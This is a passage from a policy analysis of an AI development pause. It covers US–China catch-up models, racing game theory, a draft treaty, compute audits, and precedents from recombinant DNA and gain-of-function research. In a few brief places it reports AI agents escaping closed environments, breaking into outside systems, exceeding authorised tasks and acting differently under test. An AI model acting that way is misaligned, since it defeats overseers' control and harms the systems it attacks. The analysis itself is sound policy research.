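If American companies paused and Chinese developers kept up their present speed, the Chinese developers would take about seven months to close a seven-month lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly estimate that an American pause might gain around six months.

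Gan expects catching up to take longer, because a follower makes some of its progress by copying the leader and has less left to copy as the gap closes. Suppose that the follower's own research continues at a constant speed and that copying closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. Then

catch-up time = lead × ln(1 / (1 − *d*)) / *d*,

where *d* is the share of the follower's progress that came from copying when the leader stopped. The table applies this formula to leads of different lengths.

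| Share of progress from copying | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| Half | 5.5 months | 9.7 months | 12.5 months |
| 80% | 8 months | 14 months | 18 months |

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind, gets 81% of its progress from copying and needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took the 12 months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81% from that, so the 81% is not a measurement.

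Chinese developers do copy American models. One method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output for distillation, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review is good evidence that copying is common, but it doesn't show how much Chinese progress depends on it.

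Restrictions on copying could make an American pause safer. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. A crackdown on distillation might therefore help at least as much as tighter limits on chips. However, a complete ban on chip sales, which Slotkin wants, could cut the growth of research capacity by more than the half that Gan assumes.

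A country that falls behind for a while can also recover. In Gan's scenario, if the leader stopped for three years and the follower did not, the follower would overtake it, but the leader would still reach the final level of capability first because its research is so much faster. But the follower could exploit its temporary lead, for instance by using the better model for cyberattacks.

The bigger difficulty is that a rival's AI can cause a catastrophe for everyone. Gan estimates that if the leader pauses for a year while continuing safety research, the worldwide probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. He assumes that the first country to reach the final level ends the danger from both countries. If the follower also continues to that level, the pause cuts the probability only from 99% to 94%. People who want the United States to pause alone therefore need a reason to think that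 it could later make China's AI safe too, or persuade China to stop.

### When stopping serves a state

Critics of a pause often assume that each country is better off racing, whatever the other does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that this is true only if losing control of superintelligence would not be too harmful.

In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1. In the harshest form of rivalry they consider, the winner takes everything and the loser gets 0. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it raced, and no chance if it paused. If it loses control, both states lose *C*.

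Racing makes a state faster. Two equal states have a 50% chance each if they make the same choice, but with the settings used here a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Its average payoff is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*).

The table gives one state's average payoff from each combination of choices, calculated from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues.

| This state | Its rival | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
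|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 0.28, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. When *C* is 5, each state does best by copying its rival, so the two will pause if they trust each other and race if they don't. When *C* is 10, each state does better by pausing, even if its rival races.

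The pausing state will probably lose, but pausing is still better if a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the state raced too, its chance of a safe win would rise by about 24 percentage points, from 18% to 42.5%, and the chance of a catastrophe would rise by 2.7 points, from 12.3% to 15%.

### What the result rests on

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes only one assumption. Pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses when *C* is above the first figure, and to a rival that races when *C* is above the second.

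| Assumption | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, as above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 6.8 | 32 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| A racer beats a pausing rival 68% of the time | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Pausing halves the risk instead of removing it | 3.8 | 19 |
| A leader with a 73% chance in an even race | 0.4 | 4.3 |
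| A follower with a 27% chance in an even race | 2.8 | 13.4 |

The last two rows come closest to describing the United States and China. If *C* is 5, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, and the follower should then pause as well. But if *C* is 2, the follower does better by racing while the leader pauses, so it would exploit a leader that stopped out of caution. Whether other countries would follow an American pause therefore depends partly on how they themselves rate the danger.

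The model's weakest assumption is probably that a pause removes all risk. In this model, a pause is a slower but perfectly safe way of building superintelligence, and one of the two states eventually succeeds. If researchers could make superintelligence only somewhat safer in the time available, a state would need to fear catastrophe much more before it stopped on its own.

*C* also depends on values. The scale sets a safe defeat at zero, so a government that considers domination by its rival almost as bad as human extinction has a *C* close to zero and will race. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost has been rising since 2023. These show growing concern, but not how Xi Jinping or Donald Trump would weigh extinction against defeat. Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Two of the seven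 authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

The model also has only two states, which choose once and stick to their choice. Roussel and colleagues expect more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### What Beijing wants

Chinese policymakers may value winning this race less than many Americans assume. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that they wanted to use AI to boost manufacturing, healthcare, education and other sectors, and that their goal was not AGI. China's armed forces and security agencies also want AI. If Chan is right, China would lose less from a pause on frontier training that let it keep using existing models. But Chinese companies have their own ambitions. In 2025 Alibaba's head announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

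The Chinese government treats loss of control as a serious risk in official documents. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, in which 28 countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and its 2024 national AI safety framework warned that people might lose control of future systems. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. None of these includes a proposal to halt training, and Beijing has long objected to American chip controls, so it would probably want them relaxed as part of any deal. By September 2026 the Chinese and American governments were both expressing concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

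The AI incident hotline between Washington and Beijing could be very useful if an American AI agent escaped and broke into Chinese systems, because China might otherwise take the break-in for a deliberate attack. But it doesn't limit what either country develops or let anyone inspect a data centre. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, didn't limit weapons or allow inspections either. The two governments did not agree to limit their long-range nuclear missiles until 1972.

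### When rival companies hold back

Companies face a similar choice to states, but they can change speed at any time and watch what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. In the model, safety methods improve at a steady rate, and once the more capable company gets ahead of them, a disaster could end both companies' profits for good.

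Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Let *α* measure how much a company gains from its own advances and *β* how much it loses from its rival's. Two levels of risk then matter:

(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*) × *α*.

Below the first level of risk, the companies cannot keep to a safe pace indefinitely, because either would profit by breaking away. Between the two levels, both racing and pacing are stable. Both companies would earn more by pacing, but one that slows down alone just loses its lead. Above the second level, racing is no longer stable. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half of top speed, the two levels are 0.5 and 1. If it moves at 90% of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing then becomes possible at much lower risk, because a company gives up less by waiting for safety research.

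Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have said they would slow down if others did, which resembles the middle range. An agreement could be enough for companies in that position.

Pacing is harder when companies can hide their best models. Suppose rivals learn about a model six months after a company builds it, and keeping pace with safety means developing at half of top speed. A company that secretly races then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress sooner.

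In their model, the leading company also races forever if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Supporters of a pause believe capabilities are already that far ahead. If they are right, companies cannot be relied on to stop out of self-interest, and governments would have to make them.

### The terms of one proposed treaty

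Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones as factories make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about a week to reach the lower training limit but two years to reach the upper one. A small group of hidden chips would therefore be of little use for a banned training run.

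Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would any compute threshold, so the coalition would probably have to lower its thresholds for training runs and chip clusters over time. Scher and colleagues would introduce the treaty in stages and let the coalition revise the training limits. They would also restrict research into better training methods and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions are likely to be the hardest part to enforce, since a researcher can work on a good idea with far fewer chips than a training run needs.

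Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and lose access to chips, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues believe all this would be technically sufficient if governments acted today, but they accept that the political will does not exist. They also concede that the treaty would give up America's lead. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

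### Why agreements get harder to keep

Even if both countries keep their promises, growing compute makes an agreement more fragile over time. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a breach would therefore find it before the follower caught up if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

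Inspections don't have to catch every breach to discourage cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1 if its rival finds out in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) = 32%.

At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of not being caught, so a government that wanted real protection would need much better inspections.

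As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must find breaches faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, inspections cost more than the countries gain by cooperating after about 19 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, it could never start. A verified promise to match each other's safety research would extend the original 19 months to about 25, because it makes cooperation more valuable.

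Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the underlying problem is more general. The time for responding shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so a possible remedy is for both countries to stop adding chips as well as stop training. A country planning to cheat would then gain nothing by waiting.

A smaller difference in compute between the two countries would make an agreement harder to sustain. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months. On Gan's original figures, the two countries could not sustain an agreement.

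### How auditors would check compute

Within one country, the government can require companies to open their records. Dean and Larsen propose a scheme with four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, noting whether the output feeds into training and which AI agent, if any, started the job.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and uses AI and human reviewers to separate capability research from everything else. It also estimates how much compute sat idle.
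3. It publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capability research, chosen at random so that larger projects are more likely to appear.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

The random sample could be quite effective at picking up mislabelled projects. If a company had mislabelled 10% of the compute in that category, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects was mislabelled would be about 96%. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report but 91% over four. Auditors would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled, and the sample can't reveal jobs that never entered the log.

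Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to leave compute out of the records or misclassify it. With stronger auditing, they expect the error to stay within about 6% even if companies try hard to cheat. They also want companies to be legally liable for false reports, for example by having to include the figures in their financial disclosures. Executives who could be punished for a false figure would have good reason to check it themselves.

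Frontier companies have so much compute that one could hide a lot of it within a 6% error. If the error means 6% of a company's total, OpenAI could have hidden the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025, roughly as many as it had altogether two years earlier.

### Whether a total halt is easier to check

Lifland and colleagues consider a temporary halt to all capability improvements the simplest option to enforce. A government could, for example, require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Inspectors would then mostly have to check whether chips were serving customers. Under a partial limit, they would have to decide whether each of thousands of computing jobs improved capabilities or safety, then add up the results.

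But a given amount of hidden compute matters more during a halt. Suppose 6% of compute goes undetected in each case. Gan's square-root rule then gives these speeds for capability research, compared with a company that devotes half its compute to it:

| Rule | Pace if the company complies | Pace with another 6% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No capability research | 0% of full speed | 35% of full speed |
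| Capability research limited to 20% of compute | 63% of full speed | 72% of full speed |

A cheating company could recover about a third of its normal pace during a halt, but only 9 percentage points under the limit. A halt still slows research far more than the limit, whether or not the company cheats. It also makes cheating easier to prove, because a single large training run would be a clear violation.

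The easiest pause to check would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, but it is also one of the least useful for safety. It leaves no compute for safety research, which is why this kind of pause did so little good in Gan's single-company scenario. If safety research is allowed, inspectors again have to judge what each project is for.

As one compromise, the AI Futures Project has proposed that an agreement between the United States and China allow training only in audited clusters. Inspectors could examine the work there closely and apply a simpler rule everywhere else. But they would also see some of each country's most valuable research, so both governments would have to risk leaks to get evidence that the other had stopped.

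## What evidence should change a policymaker's view

People who disagree about a pause seldom say what evidence would change their minds. A policymaker can make more progress by splitting the question into a few quantities and asking which findings would change their estimate of each.

### A rule with numbers in it

A pause is worth its cost when the catastrophe risk it removes, *p* × *r*, times the loss *L* exceeds the cost of delay *C*. If a pause also adds a risk *a* by letting rivals carry on or take the lead, the condition becomes

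(*p* × *r* − *a*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a one-year pause would cut it by 1 percentage point, but rivals would add back 0.4 points, leaving a net reduction of 0.6 points. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and that a year's delay is as bad as 8 million deaths. The pause would then prevent 48 million deaths on average, six times the harm from the delay.

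These numbers are invented, but the assumed cost is fairly high, which favors opponents of a pause. If the world lost $7 trillion of income, and preventing a death is worth $10 million, the loss would be equivalent to only 700,000 deaths. But if superintelligence could prevent every death, a year's delay would result in about 60 million deaths, and the pause would fail the test.

The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others as they were.

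| Term | Starting value | The pause stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without a pause (*p*) | 10% | Below 5% |
| Fraction of that chance removed (*r*) | 10% | Below 5% |
| Risk added through rivals (*a*) | 0.4 points | Above 0.9 points |
| Loss (*L*) | 8 billion deaths | Below 1.3 billion deaths |
| Cost of a year's delay (*C*) | 8 million deaths | Above 48 million deaths |

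Halving either *p* or *r* reverses the answer, as does slightly more than doubling *a*, but the loss or the cost would have to change sixfold. Evidence about safety research and rivals is therefore usually more valuable than a better estimate of what AI will add to the economy. For someone who also counts future generations, *L* is even larger, so the cost of delay hardly matters and the answer depends almost entirely on whether *p* × *r* is larger than *a*.

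The terms are not fully independent, because if advanced AI is less dangerous than people fear, a rival's AI is less dangerous too. If *a* shrinks in proportion to *p*, the pause remains worthwhile until *p* falls below about 1.7%. But this link doesn't hold for someone who mainly fears that an authoritarian government would dominate the world with AI it fully controlled.

### Findings that would change the answer

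| Finding | Term it changes | Direction | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit finds that safety gets a very small share of research compute | *p* up a little | Towards a pause, weakly | Outside auditors with job records |
| Serious incidents continue after companies strengthen their safeguards | *p* up | Towards | Companies, embedded evaluators, the organisations attacked |
| A year passes without serious incidents, despite thorough searches | *p* down | Away | Embedded evaluators |
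| New frontier models fail independent alignment tests | *p* up | Towards | Government testers, METR |
| Successively stronger models pass tests they were not trained on | *p* down | Away | Government testers, METR |
| Extra safety compute makes models behave much better | *r* up | Towards a pause that funds safety research | Companies, with outsiders repeating the experiments |
| Extra safety compute achieves little | *r* down | Away from a short pause | The same |
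| AI-led research keeps accelerating | *p* up | Towards, and sooner | METR, company records |
| China accepts inspectors in its data centres | *a* down | Towards | The two governments |
| China refuses checks and its developers keep catching up | *a* up | Away from pausing alone | Governments, model testers |
| Auditors find most violations planted in a trial | *a* down, *r* up | Towards | Auditors and a separate team that plants them |
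| New models rapidly lead to effective treatments | *C* up | Away | Drug regulators |

Measuring the return to safety compute, *r*, would probably be most useful, because *r* is so uncertain. Gan points out that a regulator has to write the rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause removes between 8% and 73% of the risk, depending on how productive safety research is and where the freed compute goes.

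Anthropic's April experiment with AI agents is promising, but it covered only one task. A better experiment would give comparable teams different amounts of compute for reducing the recklessness seen in the 2026 break-ins. Outsiders would then test the resulting models in situations the teams had not seen. If four times the compute halved the rate of harmful actions, *r* would look fairly high. That result would favour a pause over the status quo more than over pacing, because it would also strengthen the case for moving compute from customers to safety without stopping training.

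Evidence on AI-led research is accumulating faster. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家, though it did none of the measured work fully autonomously. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research compute in one week of July.

How much this speeds up progress is harder to establish. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a twofold speedup, but Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it within a year. Repeating the study in six months with the same tests would be more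 informative than any single estimate.

Independent checks also matter because companies describe the same evidence differently in public and in private. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR (2026) provided one such check in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse.

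Rivals could be less of a problem than the gap in months suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, which becomes more useful as AI does more of the research. If so, the United States could slow down and still recover its speed later. Parrack acknowledges the argument could weaken if China pooled its compute and American companies could not, or if export controls failed. A policymaker who accepts the argument should therefore watch chip smuggling at least as closely as rankings of Chinese models.

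An audit trial could begin without a pause. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to devote about 5% of their compute to safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. The share is low enough that little would be lost if companies used it all for capability research. Having to publish also discourages this, because rivals would get the results too. If the trial produced useful safety research, the government could raise the minimum to about 25%.

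Such a trial would be more convincing if a separate team secretly mislabelled some jobs. If auditors found 27 of 30 planted jobs, policymakers would know how often auditors detect a known kind of cheating, but not how well they cope with methods the team had not thought of.

### What each side could explain away

Support for a pause should weaken if several generations of stronger models pass independent tests and behave well in real work. Good evidence that extra safety research achieves very little should also weaken support, at least for a one-year pause. Some supporters would conclude that the pause needs to last decades, which is consistent, but a longer pause would have greater downsides and give rivals far longer to catch up.

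Supporters of a pause could dismiss a year without incidents by arguing that nobody had looked hard enough. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that people review only about 50 of them. Supporters could also dismiss good test results because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and a high share of investment in safety because the company may have relabelled other work as safety. These objections are reasonable, but someone who raises them against every reassuring result has a view that no evidence could change.

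Serious harm by a released model with all its safeguards working would probably be the most persuasive evidence for opponents of a pause. If China accepted inspectors, that should also sway anyone whose main objection is that China would race ahead. It might not sway someone who objects to giving the government more power, since inspections don't address that worry.

Opponents can explain away evidence too. They can attribute break-ins to badly designed tests, which was partly true of Anthropic's, say that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks rather than real work, and treat companies' warnings as marketing. An analysis from Fudan University notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before its June call for a pause, and that observers linked the two. If Chinese officials read the call that way, an American company's warning will do little to persuade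 them to stop.

It would help if people wrote down beforehand what result would change their minds. With the starting numbers above, a pause is worthwhile if *p* is above 5%. Someone who starts at 1% would need evidence a little over five times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one to reach that threshold. Someone who starts at 20% would need evidence almost five times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one to drop below it. A low safety share is far too weak as evidence to move either person across the threshold, but a series of independent tests might be strong enough.

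### Acting before the evidence is in

Models keep improving while policymakers wait for evidence. Suppose a pause is equally likely to cut the risk by 1.6 percentage points or raise it by 0.4, which gives the same average reduction of 0.6 points as before. After accounting for deaths caused by the delay, the pause would prevent 120 million deaths if it cuts the risk and cause 40 million if it raises it. An immediate pause would therefore prevent 40 million deaths on average.

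If a year of research would reveal which case is true, the government could wait and pause only if pausing would help. Waiting would then prevent 60 million deaths on average, more than pausing immediately, provided a later pause was still possible and in time. Pausing immediately is better if there is more than a one-in-three chance that a later pause would be impossible or too late. If the research gives the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting prevents 44 million deaths on average, and a chance of just over 9% that a later pause would be impossible or too late is enough to make pausing immediately better.

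Warnings can also arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November. If the models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, a pause meant to begin at that point would already have been more than three months late.

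Lifland and colleagues would start strict pacing roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, which their team's median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They recognise that a government waiting for this milestone might change its mind, or might not agree that AI had reached it until AI had also passed more dangerous ones. They disagree among themselves about whether strict pacing would be good today, but all favour immediate trials of a moderate version.

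A moderate slowdown could give policymakers time to collect evidence. Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-led progress by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough on its own, so governments should use the year to put more durable rules in place. In Gan's model, there is little downside to committing a fixed share to safety research before its productivity is known, unless that research also speeds up capabilities.

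Opponents can fairly object that a rushed pause might do lasting damage. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position. He also expects policymakers to try to slow AI down eventually, and warns that they will use flawed methods if nobody develops better ones first. Even people who hope never to use audits or exit conditions therefore have a good reason to trial the audits and draft the conditions now.

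Anthropic said in June that any pause would need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees compliance, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. But the Future of Life Institute found that the companies' calls for a possible pause defined none of these rules. Two earlier pauses in biology show why such rules matter.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

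In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged Berg to stop the work. Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, cloned animal genes in bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) describes how this success increased the alarm and commercial excitement.

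In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked scientists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, until an international conference had considered the risks. Over the next seven months, expert groups drafted ways to classify experiments by danger. They could not measure the danger directly without doing some of the experiments scientists had been asked to stop. *Trust in Science* quotes a participant, Philippe Kourilsky, asking how anyone could find out the truth "without taking a minimum of risk".

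About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that scientists should build containment into each experiment's design and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*). Most work could resume under one of four levels of physical containment, but the participants ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Under the original plan, the first risk estimates would be largely intuitive, and scientists would revise them as they learned more (*Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*).

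Critics thought the scientists had treated a social question as a technical one and excluded most of the people the technology might affect. Commercial pressure also continued. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the new safety rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. By the late 1970s, Yi writes, complaints about how regulation and patents affected research were overshadowing safety concerns.

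The moratorium ended quickly because its organisers had tied it to a conference rather than to proof that the research was safe. AI developers could also match precautions to risk, but containment would be harder for them. Biologists could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents escaped from closed environments twice in 2026, so a similar arrangement for AI would first need containment that works.

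### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In this debate, gain-of-function research means altering a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. The American pause followed a series of mistakes at government laboratories in 2014. Staff had shipped live anthrax by accident, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a deadly one. The mistakes showed that people at even the best laboratories could be careless, though none involved an engineered pandemic virus.

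On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped funding research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy after broad deliberation. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, but not necessary work that could wait.

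During the pause, the National Academies held two symposia, a contractor analysed the risks and benefits, and a government advisory board recommended lifting the pause once the government had an oversight system for the riskiest work. The health department adopted such a system and lifted the pause in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

The board gave its advice halfway through the 38-month pause, and scientists then waited another 19 months for officials to turn it into policy. An earlier voluntary pause on bird flu research also overran, lasting a year instead of the planned 60 days. The Sanders–Casar pause could overrun in the same way because it also depends on officials writing rules.

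Scientists disagreed about gain-of-function research from the start. One group wanted to curtail it until someone had credibly assessed the risks, while another insisted that it was essential and could be done safely. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, argued that the new system failed to recognise how different, safer experiments could serve the same purposes. Epstein notes that the rules covered only government-funded research, so a private laboratory could have continued. He also thinks the ambiguity of the term "gain-of-function" complicated policy for a decade. A ban on "advanced AI development" could have the same problem.

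### Conditions for starting and ending a pause

The conditions below are for a US pause on training above a compute threshold and on other capability research. During the pause, companies could keep serving customers and would have to meet a minimum for safety research. Any one start condition would begin the pause, and any one exit condition would end it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Condition | Who decides whether it is met |
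|---|---|---|
| Start | Within six months, models from two companies break into outside systems despite the companies' safeguards | Embedded evaluators |
| Start | A frontier model exceeds its authorised task in independent tests, and still does so after 60 days of repairs | Government testers |
| Review | Every 90 days, officials publish the audited use of compute, progress on the failed tests and the lead over foreign developers | Auditors and government testers |
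| Review | If the lead falls below three months, the regulator has 30 days to recommend continuing, ending or loosening the pause | The regulator, with a vote in Congress |
| Exit | Models from at least two companies pass new versions of the tests, and outsiders reproduce the methods that fixed them | Independent testers |
| Exit | Twelve months pass without a vote to extend the pause | Congress |

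The wording of a start condition can matter as much as the number in it. It is debatable whether the break-ins of 2026 would have met the first condition, because Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards that protect released versions. A trigger based on capability avoids that argument but can come too late. For example, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Under ptd's admittedly crude assumption that danger doubles every 5 points, danger would grow almost 150-fold between that score and 205.

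Passing the exit tests would not make a model safe by the standards of other industries. Lifland and colleagues point out that American aviation rules allow roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, while their example for AI companies is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. No practical set of tests could establish a risk as low as aviation's. The tests could show only that developers had fixed the failures that led to the pause, so limits on the pace of capability research should continue after the pause.

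The time limit exists because Chinese developers might catch up within about 7 to 14 months, and because officials might otherwise take years to finish their rules. But safety research might take longer. In Gan's scenario, a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive, the regulator will have to break one of the promises, and the law should specify which.

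Under this set of tests, the pause ends unless Congress votes to extend it. Someone who thinks the risk is very high would prefer that the pause continue until Congress votes to end it. Congress often fails to pass anything, so the choice of default could affect the length of the pause more than any of the tests.
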